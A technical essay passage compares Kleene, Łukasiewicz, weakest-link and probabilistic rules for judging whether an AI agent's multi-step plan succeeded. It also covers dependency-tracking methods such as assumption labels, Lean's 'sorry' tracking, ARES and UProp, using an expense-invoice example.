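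Strong Kleene gives a plan T or F exactly when McCarthy's rule does so for at least one ordering of the parts of each "and" and "or", since putting the deciding part first is always enough. Weak Kleene gives T or F exactly when McCarthy's rule does so for every ordering, since putting an unverified step first always produces U. An auditor can read the record in any order and should take advantage of that, but the agent can't work in any order because it needs a rate before it can file.

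A defender of McCarthy's logic can reply that running a plan and evaluating it as a whole call for different rules. During the run, the harness has to determine whether the agent may start the next step, which depends on the order of the steps. A planner beforehand and an auditor afterwards have to determine whether the whole plan succeeds, and they can use the strong Kleene tables. I see no conflict in using both, because whenever McCarthy's rule gives T or F, strong Kleene gives the same verdict. Given the same step verdicts, the auditor may settle a plan that the harness left at U, but will never overturn a T or F.

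The reply works only if the agent stops when a step fails or stays in doubt. Many agents carry on and leave the checks until later. If the report has already gone out when someone finds that the invoice was wrong, F is the correct verdict, but somebody still has to withdraw the report. *A Resourceful Reframing of Behavior Trees* (2018) rejects the law that doing something and then failing is equivalent to failing at once, because the action may have changed the state of the world. An auditor therefore needs a record of which steps ran, as well as the verdict on each.

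## The view that an unverified step has an intermediate degree of truth

A planner has to judge steps that the agent hasn't taken yet, and Łukasiewicz introduced his third truth value for claims about such future events. The Open Logic Project's *Łukasiewicz logic* quotes a passage in which he considers the claim that he will be in Warsaw at noon on 21 December of the following year. If the claim were already true, his presence would be necessary, and if it were already false, impossible. He assumed that his presence was neither necessary nor impossible, so he gave the claim a third value, ½, for "the possible".

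Unlike Kleene's U, the number 1/2 places a claim halfway between false and true, and later logics use every value between 0 and 1. On this view, a doubtful step lowers the plan's degree of truth by an amount that depends on how the logic combines the degrees.

The Open Logic Project describes an early difficulty. Łukasiewicz counted a claim as possible if its value was ½ or 1. But if "the payment will go out on Friday" has the value ½, then the contradiction "the payment will go out on Friday and it won't" also has the value ½, so it counts as possible.

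### "If U then U"

Łukasiewicz defined the conditional by

*x* → *y* = min(1, 1 − *x* + *y*)

The conditional is fully true if *y* is at least as true as *x*. Otherwise its truth value is 1 minus the difference between them. With three truth values, the formula gives this table.

| *x* → *y* | *y* = T | *y* = U | *y* = F |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = T | T | U | F |
| *x* = U | T | T | U |
| *x* = F | T | T | T |

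Only the middle entry differs from strong Kleene logic, where "if *x* then *y*" means ¬*x* ∨ *y*, so U → U is U. The Open Logic Project notes that Łukasiewicz's own reasoning about the future also implies U for this entry, because the conditional could still turn out false. But then "if *p* then *p*" would not always be true. Łukasiewicz was willing to give up "*p* or not *p*", but not this law, so he stipulated that U → U is T.

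The stipulation makes the rule non-monotone. For example, let *e* → *f* be the instruction that if an invoice is in a foreign currency, the agent converts the amount. If nobody knows whether the invoice is foreign or whether the agent converted it, the instruction counts as fulfilled, and a gate that opens on T lets the report through. If the invoice later proves to be foreign and unconverted, the verdict changes to F. The table gives T to *e* → *f* when both letters are U because it gives T to *e* → *e* when *e* is U, and its output depends only on the values on either side of the arrow.

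The conditional can also produce the opposite error. The Open Logic Project gives the formula ¬(*p* → ¬*p*) ∨ ¬(¬*p* → *p*), which is true in ordinary logic whatever *p* is. In Łukasiewicz's logic, it is F when *p* is U.

These errors matter most when a checker certifies a plan link by link, with claims of the form "if this step is right, the next one is". Suppose all five steps of a plan are unverified. Each of the four links is then U → U = T, so the checker certifies every link without having verified anything. Now someone verifies the first step. If the harness stored the links as T, it can infer that the second step is right, then the third, and so on, and one check appears to verify the whole plan. If the harness recalculates the first link instead, it gets T → U = U, and the inference stops there.

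A stored T for a link is safe only if the checker tested the connection itself, for example by confirming that the filing tool copies the figure it receives into the report unchanged.

### Ten steps at 98%

When degrees of truth can fall between 0 and 1, checking each link separately can hide a gradual loss of truth. If the first step has degree 1 and each later step is 0.05 less true than the one before, every link has degree 0.95, and so the minimum of the links is also 0.95. But after twenty links, the last step has degree 0.

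Łukasiewicz logic has a second "and", called strong conjunction, that adds up such losses:

*a* ⊙ *b* = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains strong conjunction in terms of degrees of falsity. A claim that is true to degree *x* is false to degree 1 − *x*, and strong conjunction adds the falsities of its parts, up to a maximum of 1. Twenty links that are each true to degree 0.95 have a total falsity of 1, so their strong conjunction is true to degree 0.

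This rule needs an actual estimate of each unchecked step's degree of truth. If every unchecked step instead gets U = ½, then U ⊙ U = ½ + ½ − 1 = 0, and any plan with two unchecked steps counts as failed, even though both steps may have worked.

The natural estimate for an agent to make is the probability that a step worked. A payment, for example, either went through or didn't, so it can't be 0.98 true. A third rule for "all steps succeed" multiplies the steps' probabilities. The three rules give these results.

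| Plan | Minimum | Product | Strong conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at 0.60, nine certain | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 steps at 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 20 steps at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 50 steps at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

If only one step is doubtful, the choice of rule makes no difference. The rules give different results when several steps are somewhat doubtful, and a step that a checker marked T can also be doubtful, because checkers make mistakes.

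The minimum and the strong conjunction are the highest and lowest probabilities of success that the plan can have, given the probabilities of its steps. Suppose a ten-step plan is run 100 times and each step fails in two of the runs. If all ten steps fail in the same two runs, perhaps because of a network outage, 98 runs succeed. No more than 98 can succeed, because each step alone spoils two. If no two steps fail in the same run, the 20 failures spoil 20 runs, which is the most they can spoil, and 80 succeed. With twenty steps that each fail in five runs, the failures can spoil all 100.

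The product assumes that the steps fail independently. Its result for ten steps, 0.82, is close to the lower limit because independent failures seldom occur in the same run. No table can give the true figure from the steps' probabilities alone, because that figure also depends on how the failures overlap.

### The weakest link

Taking the minimum means judging a plan by its weakest step. *Weakest link, prioritized default logic and principles in argumentation* (Pardo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the philosopher Thomas Reid, who wrote in 1786 that the evidence for the last conclusion in a chain of reasoning "can be no greater than that of the weakest link". That is only an upper limit, and all three rules in the table satisfy it. In 1995 the philosopher John Pollock replaced the limit with an equality, making a conclusion exactly as strong as the weakest premise or inference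 behind it.

Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, reaffirmed this principle as part of the theory behind OSCAR, a design for artificial agents that draw conclusions and withdraw them when new evidence arrives. The minimum applies when no other argument bears on the conclusion. Pollock also denied that two arguments for the same conclusion can support it more strongly than either does alone. On this view, if a backup source agrees with the main source about an exchange rate, it adds no support, even though two independent sources would seldom make the same mistake.

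The lottery paradox is an obvious problem for the principle. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, there is excellent reason to believe that any given ticket will lose. If a conclusion is as strong as its weakest premise, there seems to be equally good reason to believe that every ticket will lose, but one of them must win. Pollock replies that the arguments defeat one another. Since some ticket will win, the claims that all the other tickets will lose imply that the remaining one will win. The same reasoning applies to every ticket, so a rational agent accepts none of these claims and can't combine them to conclude that every ticket will lose.

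This reply doesn't carry over to a long plan, because it relies on one ticket having to win, and nothing guarantees that one of twenty steps will fail. The arguments for the steps therefore don't defeat one another, and the principle gives the plan a strength of 0.95. A record showing that most such plans fail could defeat that conclusion, but that would be a correction to the minimum.

*Structured Abductive-Deductive-Inductive Reasoning for LLMs via Algebraic Invariants* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) applies the principle to language models. It describes a program that runs alongside a model and keeps a graph of the model's claims. Each claim has a reliability score between 0 and 1, which can't exceed the score of any claim or evidence it rests on. The program also caps the score according to how far the claim has been tested. An untested conjecture gets at most 0.35, and a claim consistent with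 existing knowledge but without empirical support gets at most 0.75.

In their main example, a model's argument has three steps: Python can't run threads truly in parallel (0.95), so threads can't speed up heavy computation (0.85), so all Python programs should use multiple processes (0.40). The last step is an overgeneralization. The minimum gives the argument 0.40, while the average gives it 0.73 despite the mistake. This is a good reason not to average, but it doesn't favour the minimum over the product (0.32) or the strong conjunction (0.20), which also give the argument a low score.

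Gilda and Gilda also give a mathematical argument for the minimum. Among continuous rules of this general kind, known as t-norms, it is the only one for which combining *x* with *x* gives *x*. But requiring this assumes the point in dispute, because it makes two steps at 0.95 as reliable as one. The requirement they actually list is weaker, that a single premise keeps its own score, and the product also satisfies it. They accept the product for independent evidence.

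Before taking the minimum, their program subtracts a penalty from the earlier claim's score if that claim comes from another context. The penalty is 0.1 for a similar context and 0.4 for a different one, and the score never goes below 0. Subtracting 0.1 is the same as taking the strong conjunction with 0.9. Doubt therefore builds up along a chain that keeps changing context, while a chain that stays in one context keeps the score of its weakest member, however long it is.

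Gilda and Gilda tested 100 properties of the program, each on more than 100,000 random cases. These tests show that the code follows its rules, but not that a score of 0.95 means success 95% of the time. The caps are adjustable defaults that nobody has calibrated against outcomes, and the trials with GPT-4o are preliminary.

Gilda and Gilda also cite possibilistic logic in support of the minimum, and it provides a firmer basis. In that logic, a claim is more certain the less plausible its falsity is. A plan's degree of certainty therefore depends on the most plausible way for it to fail, and adding equally plausible ways to fail doesn't lower it. This measure is coherent, but it doesn't predict how often the plan will fail.

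### Adding up the doubt

To predict whether a whole plan will work, we have to add together the doubts about its steps. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, define the uncertainty of a claim as the probability that it is false. They begin with a theorem, which Ernest Adams proved in 1965, that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. When the premises are that each step worked and the conclusion is that they all did, this sum gives a lower limit on the conclusion's probability, which is the same value that Łukasiewicz's strong conjunction gives.

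A premise is essential if the conclusion doesn't follow without it. If every premise is essential, the theorem's limit is the best possible, because the conclusion's uncertainty can reach the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1. If each step has an uncertainty of *ε*, the guarantee therefore disappears at 1/*ε* steps, which is 50 steps at 0.98 or 20 at 0.95.

Fallbacks are not essential. Adams and Levine work through the conclusion *A* ∧ (*B* ∨ *C*), which has the same form as the invoice plan without the filing. Its maximum uncertainty is the uncertainty of *A* plus the smaller of the uncertainties of *B* and *C*, capped at 1, so the less reliable fallback adds nothing to that maximum.

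Suppose the uncertainty in the full invoice plan is 2% for the invoice, 10% for the main exchange-rate source, 5% for the backup and 1% for the filing. The plan's uncertainty is then at most 2 + 5 + 1 = 8%. If the steps are independent, it is about 3.5%, because both sources fail only 0.5% of the time. At best it is 2%, the uncertainty of the invoice.

A developer can also use the theorem to decide what to check. Adams and Levine weight each premise by how much its uncertainty adds to the limit, and suggest taking the most care over the premises with the largest weights. Here the invoice, the filing and the backup each have a weight of 1, so removing one percentage point of doubt from any of them lowers the limit by one point. The main source has a weight of 0 until it becomes more reliable than the backup. A program that took the minimum over all four steps and ignored how they combine would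 have the reviewer check the main source first.

Redundancy offers less protection than it seems to if failures are correlated. Suppose an agent consults three sources, each wrong 10% of the time, and needs at least two to be right. If the sources err independently, the agent fails 2.8% of the time. But if errors always come in pairs, the agent can fail 15% of the time even though each source is still wrong only 10% of the time, so the majority is less reliable than a single source. Adams and Levine treat independence as an empirical assumption, and they call an argument "deceptively deductive" if it is formally valid but its conclusion is probable only because of that assumption.

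A weaker conclusion can stay fairly certain even when it rests on many more uncertain premises. In their example of a survey of 1,000 people, each answer has a 2% chance of being wrong. The theorem guarantees nothing about the claim that all 1,000 answers are right, but the claim that more than 900 are right has an uncertainty of at most 20%. On average, 20 answers are wrong, and the claim is false only if at least 100 are, which can happen in at most a fifth of such surveys. If an agent has processed 1,000 receipts with the same 2% chance of error on each, it could report with at least 80% confidence that more than 900 are correct, even if it knows nothing about how the errors are related.

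These results leave out conditional premises, whose probabilities Adams and Levine would measure as conditional probabilities. They note that the limit can then involve a product of probabilities instead of a sum of uncertainties. For a chain of steps, the product is exact:

P(all steps work) = P(*s*₁) · P(*s*₂ given *s*₁) · P(*s*₃ given *s*₁ and *s*₂) · …

This equation holds whether or not the steps are independent. If each of ten steps works in 98% of the runs in which every earlier step worked, the plan succeeds about 82% of the time. Multiplying success rates measured over all runs, including those in which an earlier step failed, can give the wrong answer when the failures are related.

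The equation also fixes the link-by-link certificate. The link "if this step is right, the next one is" now has to be supported by evidence from cases where the earlier steps were right. It no longer counts as true just because both steps are unverified.

### Where the minimum is good enough

The weakest-link rule gives a plan of 20 steps, each at 0.95, the same score as a single step at 0.95. If the steps fail independently, the longer plan succeeds only 36% of the time. The rule therefore overestimates the chance of success for long plans with many slightly uncertain steps.

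The minimum reflects only the largest uncertainty, while the lower limit reflects all of them, so the rule can overstate a plan's chances by at most the sum of the other uncertainties. For ten steps at 0.98, that sum is 0.18, which is too much for most purposes. For one step at 0.60 and nine at 0.999, it is only 0.009. The rule is therefore safe for a plan with one seriously doubtful step if the remaining doubts add up to little.

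It is also accurate if all the failures have one cause. If every step uses the same login and fails only when the login fails, the plan is as reliable as each of its steps.

A third use is for grades that only rank steps, such as "weak", "fair" and "strong". Such grades can't be added or multiplied, but we can still take their minimum. Pardo and colleagues compare the weakest-link rule with the last-link rule, which gives an argument the strength of its final inference. Some authors prefer the last-link rule for legal reasoning, but it would be dangerous for an agent's plan, because a plan that ended in a well-confirmed filing would be graded strong even if it relied on a poorly supported exchange rate.

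Pardo and colleagues also discuss a refinement, "disjoint weakest link", for comparing two arguments that share a weak part. The plain minimum ranks them equally, whereas disjoint weakest link ignores the shared part and compares the rest. An agent choosing between two exchange-rate sources for the same doubtful invoice could use it to pick the better source.

When probabilities are available, a gate can use both limits. Suppose it requires a 90% chance of success. If the minimum is below 0.90, the gate can reject the plan, because the plan would fall short however the failures were related. If the strong conjunction is at least 0.90, the gate can open, because the plan would meet the requirement in every case. Up to five steps at 0.98 or two at 0.95 satisfy this condition. Otherwise, the answer depends on how the failures are related, and the gate should return U. It should do so for ten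 steps at 0.98, even if a checker has marked every one of them T.

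## The view that doubt should follow dependencies, not truth tables

Each rule so far computes a plan's verdict from the verdicts or scores of its steps, and each can go wrong when the steps are connected. An agent may use a doubtful exchange rate even though a confirmed one is available, or one network fault may spoil two sources. Since the 1990s, the computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade have argued that no truth table can give the right answer in every case if the extra truth value means "unknown". If they are right, the software needs a record of how the steps are connected, so that doubt about one step can pass to whatever relies on it.

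### Why no table can compute "unknown"

In *A Crash Course on Generalized Possibilistic Logic*, Dubois and Prade (2018) argue that "unknown" describes somebody's information. It is an alternative to "known to be true" and "known to be false", and treating it as an alternative to "true" and "false" is a mistake. A claim and its negation can therefore both be unknown, although one of them is certainly true. As the comparison with supervaluation showed, a truth table can't distinguish this case from two unrelated unknowns, because it represents both as U ∨ U.

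Adding more values between true and false doesn't help. Dubois and Prade (1994), in *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?*, allow tables for claims that can be partly true, such as "the room is warm", but show that degrees of uncertainty about claims that are simply true or false can't follow tables for every connective. For a fair coin toss, "heads" and "tails" each have a probability of 0.5. "Heads or tails" has a probability of 1, but "heads or heads" has a probability of 0.5, so a table for "or" would need two different results for the inputs 0.5 and 0.5.

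Dubois and Prade use a simple logic called MEL to show exactly what the tables leave out. Let *E* be the set of situations that an agent has not ruled out. The formula □*p* means that the agent knows *p*, and it holds if *p* is true in every situation in *E*. A claim is unknown if neither □*p* nor □¬*p* holds. Knowledge passes through "and" without loss, because knowing *p* ∧ *q* is the same as knowing both parts. It doesn't pass through "or" in the same way:

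□*p* ∨ □*q* implies □(*p* ∨ *q*), but not the other way round

When strong Kleene logic gives T to *p* ∨ *q*, it means □*p* ∨ □*q*, that the agent knows *p* or knows *q*. Dubois and Prade point out that it can't express □(*p* ∨ *q*), that the agent knows at least one is true but not necessarily which. An agent can easily know only this much. For example, a validation service might report that one of two exchange rates passed its test but not record which. The agent then knows that at least one source was right, but the strong tables return U because both sources are individually unverified.

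A defender of the tables can reply that they are easy to compute and err on the safe side. If the strong Kleene tables return T or F, that value holds however the unverified steps turn out. At worst, they return U for a plan that more careful reasoning would settle, and someone runs an unnecessary check.

Ciucci, Dubois and Lawry (2014), in *Borderline vs. unknown*, prove a result that supports this reply. For formulas built only from "and" and "or", the strong tables give the best available verdict as long as it is possible that all the unverified steps worked and also possible that all of them failed. This holds even if the steps are dependent, as when two exchange-rate sources share a network and are either both right or both wrong. The tables fall short in the validation service example because the service's report rules out the possibility that both sources failed.

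This is because a step's success can never turn a plan from true to false if the plan is written without "not". If the plan holds even when every unverified step has failed, it holds in every other case, and the truth tables show that it does. The invoice plan has this form, so Dubois and Prade's objection applies to it only if the agent has information that links the steps, such as the report from the validation service.

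The reply defends the truth tables, but however cautious they are, the formula *a* ∧ (*b* ∨ *c*) ∧ *d* still doesn't record which exchange rate the report used.

### Labels that list the unverified steps

Programs have kept such records since the 1970s. *Assumption Based Reasoning and Clause Management Systems* (Kean and Tsiknis, 1990) describes a truth maintenance system as a subsystem that manages how a problem-solving program uses assumptions. Jon Doyle built an early one, which stored the reasons for each belief so that the program could find what to withdraw when a reason failed. His system worked with one set of beliefs at a time. In *An Assumption Based TMS* (1986), de Kleer instead attached each result to the sets of assumptions it follows from. The same database can then hold contradictory assumptions, and the program can compare what follows from each.

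For an agent, the assumptions are that the unverified steps worked. A result's label lists the ones it rests on:

- A verified step adds nothing to the label.
- An unverified step adds its own name.
- A result that needs several inputs gets all the names in their labels.
- If there are several independent ways to support a result, the label keeps a separate set for each and discards any set that contains a smaller one.

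Suppose a checker has verified everything in the invoice plan except the main exchange rate (*b*), and the log shows that the agent used that rate.

| Claim | Unverified steps it rests on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found the right invoice | none | T |
| At least one source gave a correct rate | none | T |
| The dollar amount in the report is right | *b* | U |
| The report arrived | none | T |
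| The agent told the employee the right amount | *b* | U |

The plan depends on the amount being right, so it is also unverified, and its label identifies the check that would settle it. If someone confirms *b*, every label becomes empty and the plan is verified. If someone refutes *b*, the harness can find the two claims that rest on it and leave the others unchanged. The agent can then correct the report with the backup rate and write to the employee again, without repeating the invoice search.

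De Kleer warns against confusing a lack of belief in a claim with belief in its negation. When someone refutes *b*, the claim about the amount loses its support, but that doesn't prove the amount is wrong. The agent might have made an arithmetical mistake that cancelled the error. A claim that loses its support should therefore become U, and it should become F only when there is evidence against the claim itself. Recalculating the amount with the confirmed rate would provide that evidence here.

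Labels can also reveal a failure that no check of a single step has found. Suppose the agent converts a hotel bill with the main rate and a taxi fare from the same day with the backup rate. Nobody has verified either rate, but they differ by 8%. The truth tables mark the claim that both amounts are right as unknown, since U ∧ U = U. The label shows that this claim depends on both *b* and *c*, and the program can detect that they can't both be true. The report therefore contains at least one wrong amount, though nobody knows which.

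They don't solve Dubois and Prade's original puzzle automatically. In the earlier plan to append to a file if it exists and create it otherwise, success has two alternative labels, "the file exists" and "the file doesn't exist". A basic system uses rules of the form "if these claims hold, so does that one", so it doesn't infer that one of the two labels must hold. The developer has to add that rule or use supervaluation, which tries both cases.

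Label size is another difficulty. DeCoste (1991) reports that the labels in de Kleer's system tend to grow combinatorially as problems become more complex, and presents a version that can compress a whole label into one assumption. The growth comes from alternative sources of support. If a plan has ten necessary parts and either of two unverified sources could support each one, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of assumptions that would make the plan succeed. After a run, the log usually records which source the agent used, so each result needs only one set, which can't contain more names than there are unverified steps.

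### Proofs and plans with assumptions attached

Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, keeps a record of this kind. A mathematician who hasn't yet proved a lemma can write "sorry" in place of the proof and continue. Lean accepts the lemma with a warning, and anyone can check which axioms a later theorem depends on. If the theorem's proof uses the unfinished lemma, directly or through other results, the list includes a special axiom that stands for "sorry". Theorems that don't use the lemma are unaffected.

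The list describes only the proof that the mathematician wrote. A theorem proved from an unfinished lemma stays marked even if a complete proof is available elsewhere, just as a report that used an unverified rate stays unverified even if a confirmed rate was available. The special axiom doesn't identify which lemma is unfinished, but the mathematician can make the list show this by declaring the lemma as an axiom with its own name.

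A planner can attach assumptions to a plan before any step has run. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (Sharafi and Shahbazi, 2026) describes a planner called APT that works with a database of facts and rules for inferring more facts from them. When a plan needs a fact that the database neither implies nor contradicts, APT assumes it and returns a "hypothetical plan", a sequence of actions together with the assumptions it depends on. It then looks for further actions that would make the assumptions true.

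Their main example is about getting a person called Amir into a laboratory. The database says only that Amir is registered.

1. Entering requires clearance, so APT assumes that Amir is cleared.
2. The rules define "cleared" as trained and holding a pass. APT adds actions to train Amir and issue a pass.
3. Training requires being qualified, which is also unknown, so APT assumes it.
4. The rules say that a certified person is qualified. APT adds an action to certify Amir, which requires only registration.

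With no assumptions left, APT simulates the four actions in order (certify, train, issue the pass, enter) to test the complete plan. A planner that went through only one round would have returned a plan that still depended on the assumption "Amir is qualified". APT also stops at a preset depth, so some of its plans can still contain assumptions. Even for plans of limited length, the worst-case running time grows at least doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

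This method removes an assumption by making it true. For example, an agent that isn't sure whether an employee has permission to claim an expense could request permission. The method doesn't work for an assumption about something that has already happened, such as last Tuesday's exchange rate. The agent has to check that kind of assumption and, if the check is inconclusive, keep it attached to the plan.

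In *Lean4Agent*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use Lean to examine agent workflows. A language model annotates each step with preconditions, which must hold before the step starts, and postconditions, which should hold after it finishes. Lean then checks that earlier steps establish everything each later step requires. For example, it can detect a step that reads a field no earlier step has filled in.

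The proof depends on an assumption called LLMExec, which is that if a step's preconditions hold, the language model can carry out the step so that its postconditions hold too. A proof about a ten-step workflow therefore still rests on ten steps that would be labeled unverified. It removes doubt about whether the steps fit together, but not about whether each one will work. The assumption is also only that a correct result is possible, not that the model will produce it on a given run.

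Wang and colleagues therefore also check what happened during the run. Lean evaluates the conditions it can decide, Python programs test others (such as whether a web address responds), and a language model judges those written only in ordinary language. This can show which step broke the assumption.

In tests with five models on 50 hard programming problems and 100 questions about AI papers, workflows that passed the advance check outperformed those that failed by an average of 11.94%. That suggests the check finds real defects. But a workflow can still go wrong at any step after passing, or produce correct answers despite failing. The language model may also write the wrong conditions, in which case Lean proves something about a workflow the developer didn't intend.

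### ARES: keeping a claim with a certain probability

A label shows that a result depends on a doubtful step but not how doubtful the result is. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, present ARES, a method that passes a numerical score along a chain of claims. It uses an entailment model, which estimates the probability that a set of premises supports a claim. For example, such a model might return 0.85 for "Sarah is going for an evening run" given that Sarah put on running shoes and stretched by the sidewalk as the sun was setting.

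ARES works through the chain in order.

1. It starts with the facts given at the outset and keeps each one with a preset probability, which is 1 if the fact is certain.
2. It asks the entailment model how strongly the claims kept so far support the next claim, and records the answer.
3. It keeps the new claim as a premise with that probability and otherwise leaves it out.
4. After reaching the end of the chain, it starts again with new random choices. A claim's score is the average of the answers recorded for it over all the runs.

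Suppose step 1 is "the main exchange rate is right", with support of 0.8. Step 2 is "the amount in the report is right", with support of 0.9 if step 1 is among the premises and 0.1 if it isn't. ARES keeps step 1 in 80% of runs, so the score for step 2 is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A third step, "the report reached the accounts department", uses neither claim. If its support is 0.95 with or without those claims as premises, its score stays at 0.95.

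The 0.74 is a score for step 2 alone. If a plan needs both steps, the relevant figure is the share of runs in which ARES keeps both, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If it needs all three, the figure is 0.72 × 0.95 = 0.684. A developer could extend this to any plan by evaluating the plan's formula in each run, with kept claims counted as true and the others as false. That would be a weighted form of supervaluation, and it would account for fallbacks and shared causes, which a truth table cannot represent.

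These numbers are probabilities of success only if the score for a claim with a step left out equals the chance that the claim is right when that step is wrong. When ARES leaves out step 1, the entailment model receives no claim about the exchange rate, rather than a claim that the rate is wrong. The 0.1 therefore measures how well the remaining premises support the amount. A probability calculation needs the chance that the amount is right when the rate is wrong, which may be close to 0. You et al. also distinguish a claim that the premises don't support from one that is provably false, so a score near 0 can mean U as well as F.

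The number of runs determines how precisely ARES estimates the scores. For *N* runs, the probability that the estimate for a single claim is off by more than *ε* is at most 2e^(−2*Nε*²), by a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. With *m* claims, the probability that any estimate is off by that much is at most *m* times as large. To keep it below *δ*, ARES needs

*N* ≥ ln(2*m*/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

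For ten steps, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is ln(400)/0.02, or about 300 runs. (The figure of 265 that You and colleagues give for ten steps corresponds to 90% confidence.) A longer chain needs few extra runs (about 380 in total for 50 steps), but halving the permitted error quadruples the number. Each run can require a call to the entailment model for every step, so ten steps can take up to 3,000 calls. ARES avoids many of them by reusing the answer when the same premises and claim recur. In practice it used 3% to 31% of the theoretical number of samples.

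The guarantee covers only sampling error, so if the entailment model is wrong about a step, more runs give a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

You et al. tested ARES on four sets of reasoning chains, with GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Qwen3-4B as entailment models. The table compares it with a language model that judges the whole chain at once and with a method that checks each claim against all earlier claims, including bad ones. The scores are macro-F1, as in Allen et al.'s experiment.

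| Benchmark and model | ARES | Judge of the whole chain | Check against all earlier claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench, GPT-4o-mini | 0.640 | 0.643 | 0.596 |
| PRMBench, Qwen3-4B | 0.636 | 0.675 | 0.641 |
| DeltaBench, GPT-4o-mini | 0.708 | 0.381 | 0.699 |
| DeltaBench, Qwen3-4B | 0.498 | 0.494 | 0.506 |
| ClaimTrees, GPT-4o-mini | 0.903 | 0.628 | 0.491 |
| ClaimTrees, Qwen3-4B | 0.723 | 0.502 | 0.480 |
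| CaptainCookRecipes, GPT-4o-mini | 0.633 | 0.530 | 0.428 |
| CaptainCookRecipes, Qwen3-4B | 0.517 | 0.366 | 0.384 |

The largest gains are on ClaimTrees, an artificial set of proofs that You and colleagues built to contain errors that spread. In one example, a chain applies a rule that doesn't exist and then draws a valid conclusion from the result. ARES scored both steps 0, while the judge rejected the rule but accepted the conclusion. With GPT-4o-mini, ARES kept a macro-F1 of at least 0.89 on chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4.

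On PRMBench, the plain judge tied with ARES when both used GPT-4o-mini and beat it when both used Qwen3-4B. You et al. explain that errors spread less in naturally occurring chains, and that annotators didn't always mark the later steps as wrong. ARES therefore helps most when a chain is long and its later steps rely on the faulty one, which may or may not be true of an agent's plan.

ARES also assumes that someone has already divided the reasoning into separate claims. A step such as "find the invoice and convert the amount" would get a single score, and the method couldn't show which half was doubtful.

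### UProp: uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions

ARES scores claims after a model has written them. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, measure how much an agent's decisions vary when it does the same job several times. They use entropy, which is 0 if the agent always makes the same decision and rises as its decisions become more varied. For a job with two decisions, *y*₁ and *y*₂, the uncertainty of the second one has two parts:

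H(*y*₂) = H(*y*₂ given *y*₁) + I(*y*₂; *y*₁)

The term H(*y*₂ given *y*₁) is the decision's own uncertainty, which remains once the earlier decision is fixed. The mutual information, I(*y*₂; *y*₁), is the part it inherits from the earlier decision.

Suppose an agent picks between two exchange-rate sources with equal probability, the sources give different rates, and the agent always files the amount that follows from the rate it gets. The filed amount has one bit of uncertainty, all inherited from the choice of source. If the agent instead ignored the rate and chose between two amounts at random, the filed amount would also have one bit of uncertainty, but all of it would come from the filing step. Settling which source to use would fix the first case, while the second requires fixing the filing step.

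Calculating the inherited part exactly would mean exploring every possible course of the job, so UProp estimates it from a sample. By default, it follows ten complete runs and draws ten possible decisions at each step, and the agent carries out one of them. Duan and colleagues tested how well the resulting uncertainty scores separated successful runs from failed ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

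On tasks in a Linux operating system, UProp scored an average of 0.771 across five models, against 0.748 for the best existing method, which averages the uncertainty of the separate steps. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several searches to answer, it scored 0.628 against 0.593. These gains are modest, and the older method did slightly better for two combinations of model and benchmark. Removing the inherited part lowered UProp's score on the Linux tasks by about 5 percentage points on average, while removing the decision's own part lowered it by about 3.

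UProp's estimate of inherited uncertainty follows dependencies less closely than its definition does. The estimate is based on how much the alternatives at each earlier step differ from the one the agent chose, and it doesn't measure whether those alternatives would change the later decision. An agent's uncertainty about the wording of an email would therefore add to its estimated uncertainty about an unrelated payment. Duan and colleagues found that inherited uncertainty dominates after the first few steps, but part of that effect may come from the method, which adds a term for every earlier decision.

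There are two other obstacles to using UProp on real plans. Ten runs of a job that sends payments would send ten sets of payments unless the developer has a safe copy of the system to test on. Consistent choices can also be wrong, and an agent that always chooses the same outdated exchange rate has an uncertainty of 0.

### When the record or the numbers are wrong

A missing link in the record is more dangerous than an extra one, because it makes a doubtful result look sound, while an extra link only leads to an unnecessary check of a sound result. Suppose a doubtful rate affects a final report through a chain of ten links, and the software has a 95% chance of recording each link, independently of the others. The doubt then reaches the report only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). In the other 40% or so of cases, the report's label is empty and a gate lets it through. Strong Kleene tables can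 produce a similar error when the formula is wrong, but weak Kleene tables can't, because they keep the whole plan at U without any record of dependencies.

Some links are easy to record. If a program passes the exchange-rate tool's output directly to the filing tool, the harness can log the connection. Tools that write to shared files also create links, as with the overwritten draft. Other links leave no trace in the data. For example, the agent may use a doubtful rate to decide that an expense is below $500 and doesn't need a manager's approval. The agent then skips the approval step because of the rate, even if the report states the amount only in euros.

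The hardest dependencies to record are those that pass through the conversation the language model reads. If the harness counts everything in the conversation as a dependency, the labels become almost as strict as the weak Kleene tables. If it counts only the values that appear in the call, it misses anything that influenced the model indirectly. Hiding results from the model, as FIDES does, can reduce both problems. Otherwise the dependencies have to be worked out afterwards, and it is an open question whether a model can do that reliably.

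An error in one step's estimated support can also change a gate's decision. In the ARES example, if the true support for the exchange rate is 0.6 instead of 0.8, the score for the amount falls from 0.74 to 0.58 and no longer passes a gate set at 0.7. The benchmark results don't show that such scores are accurate. The threshold for marking an error was chosen by trying different values on labelled examples, so a method can do well there just by ranking bad steps below good ones. A gate that requires a 90% chance of success works as intended only if steps scored 0.9 succeed nine times out of ten.

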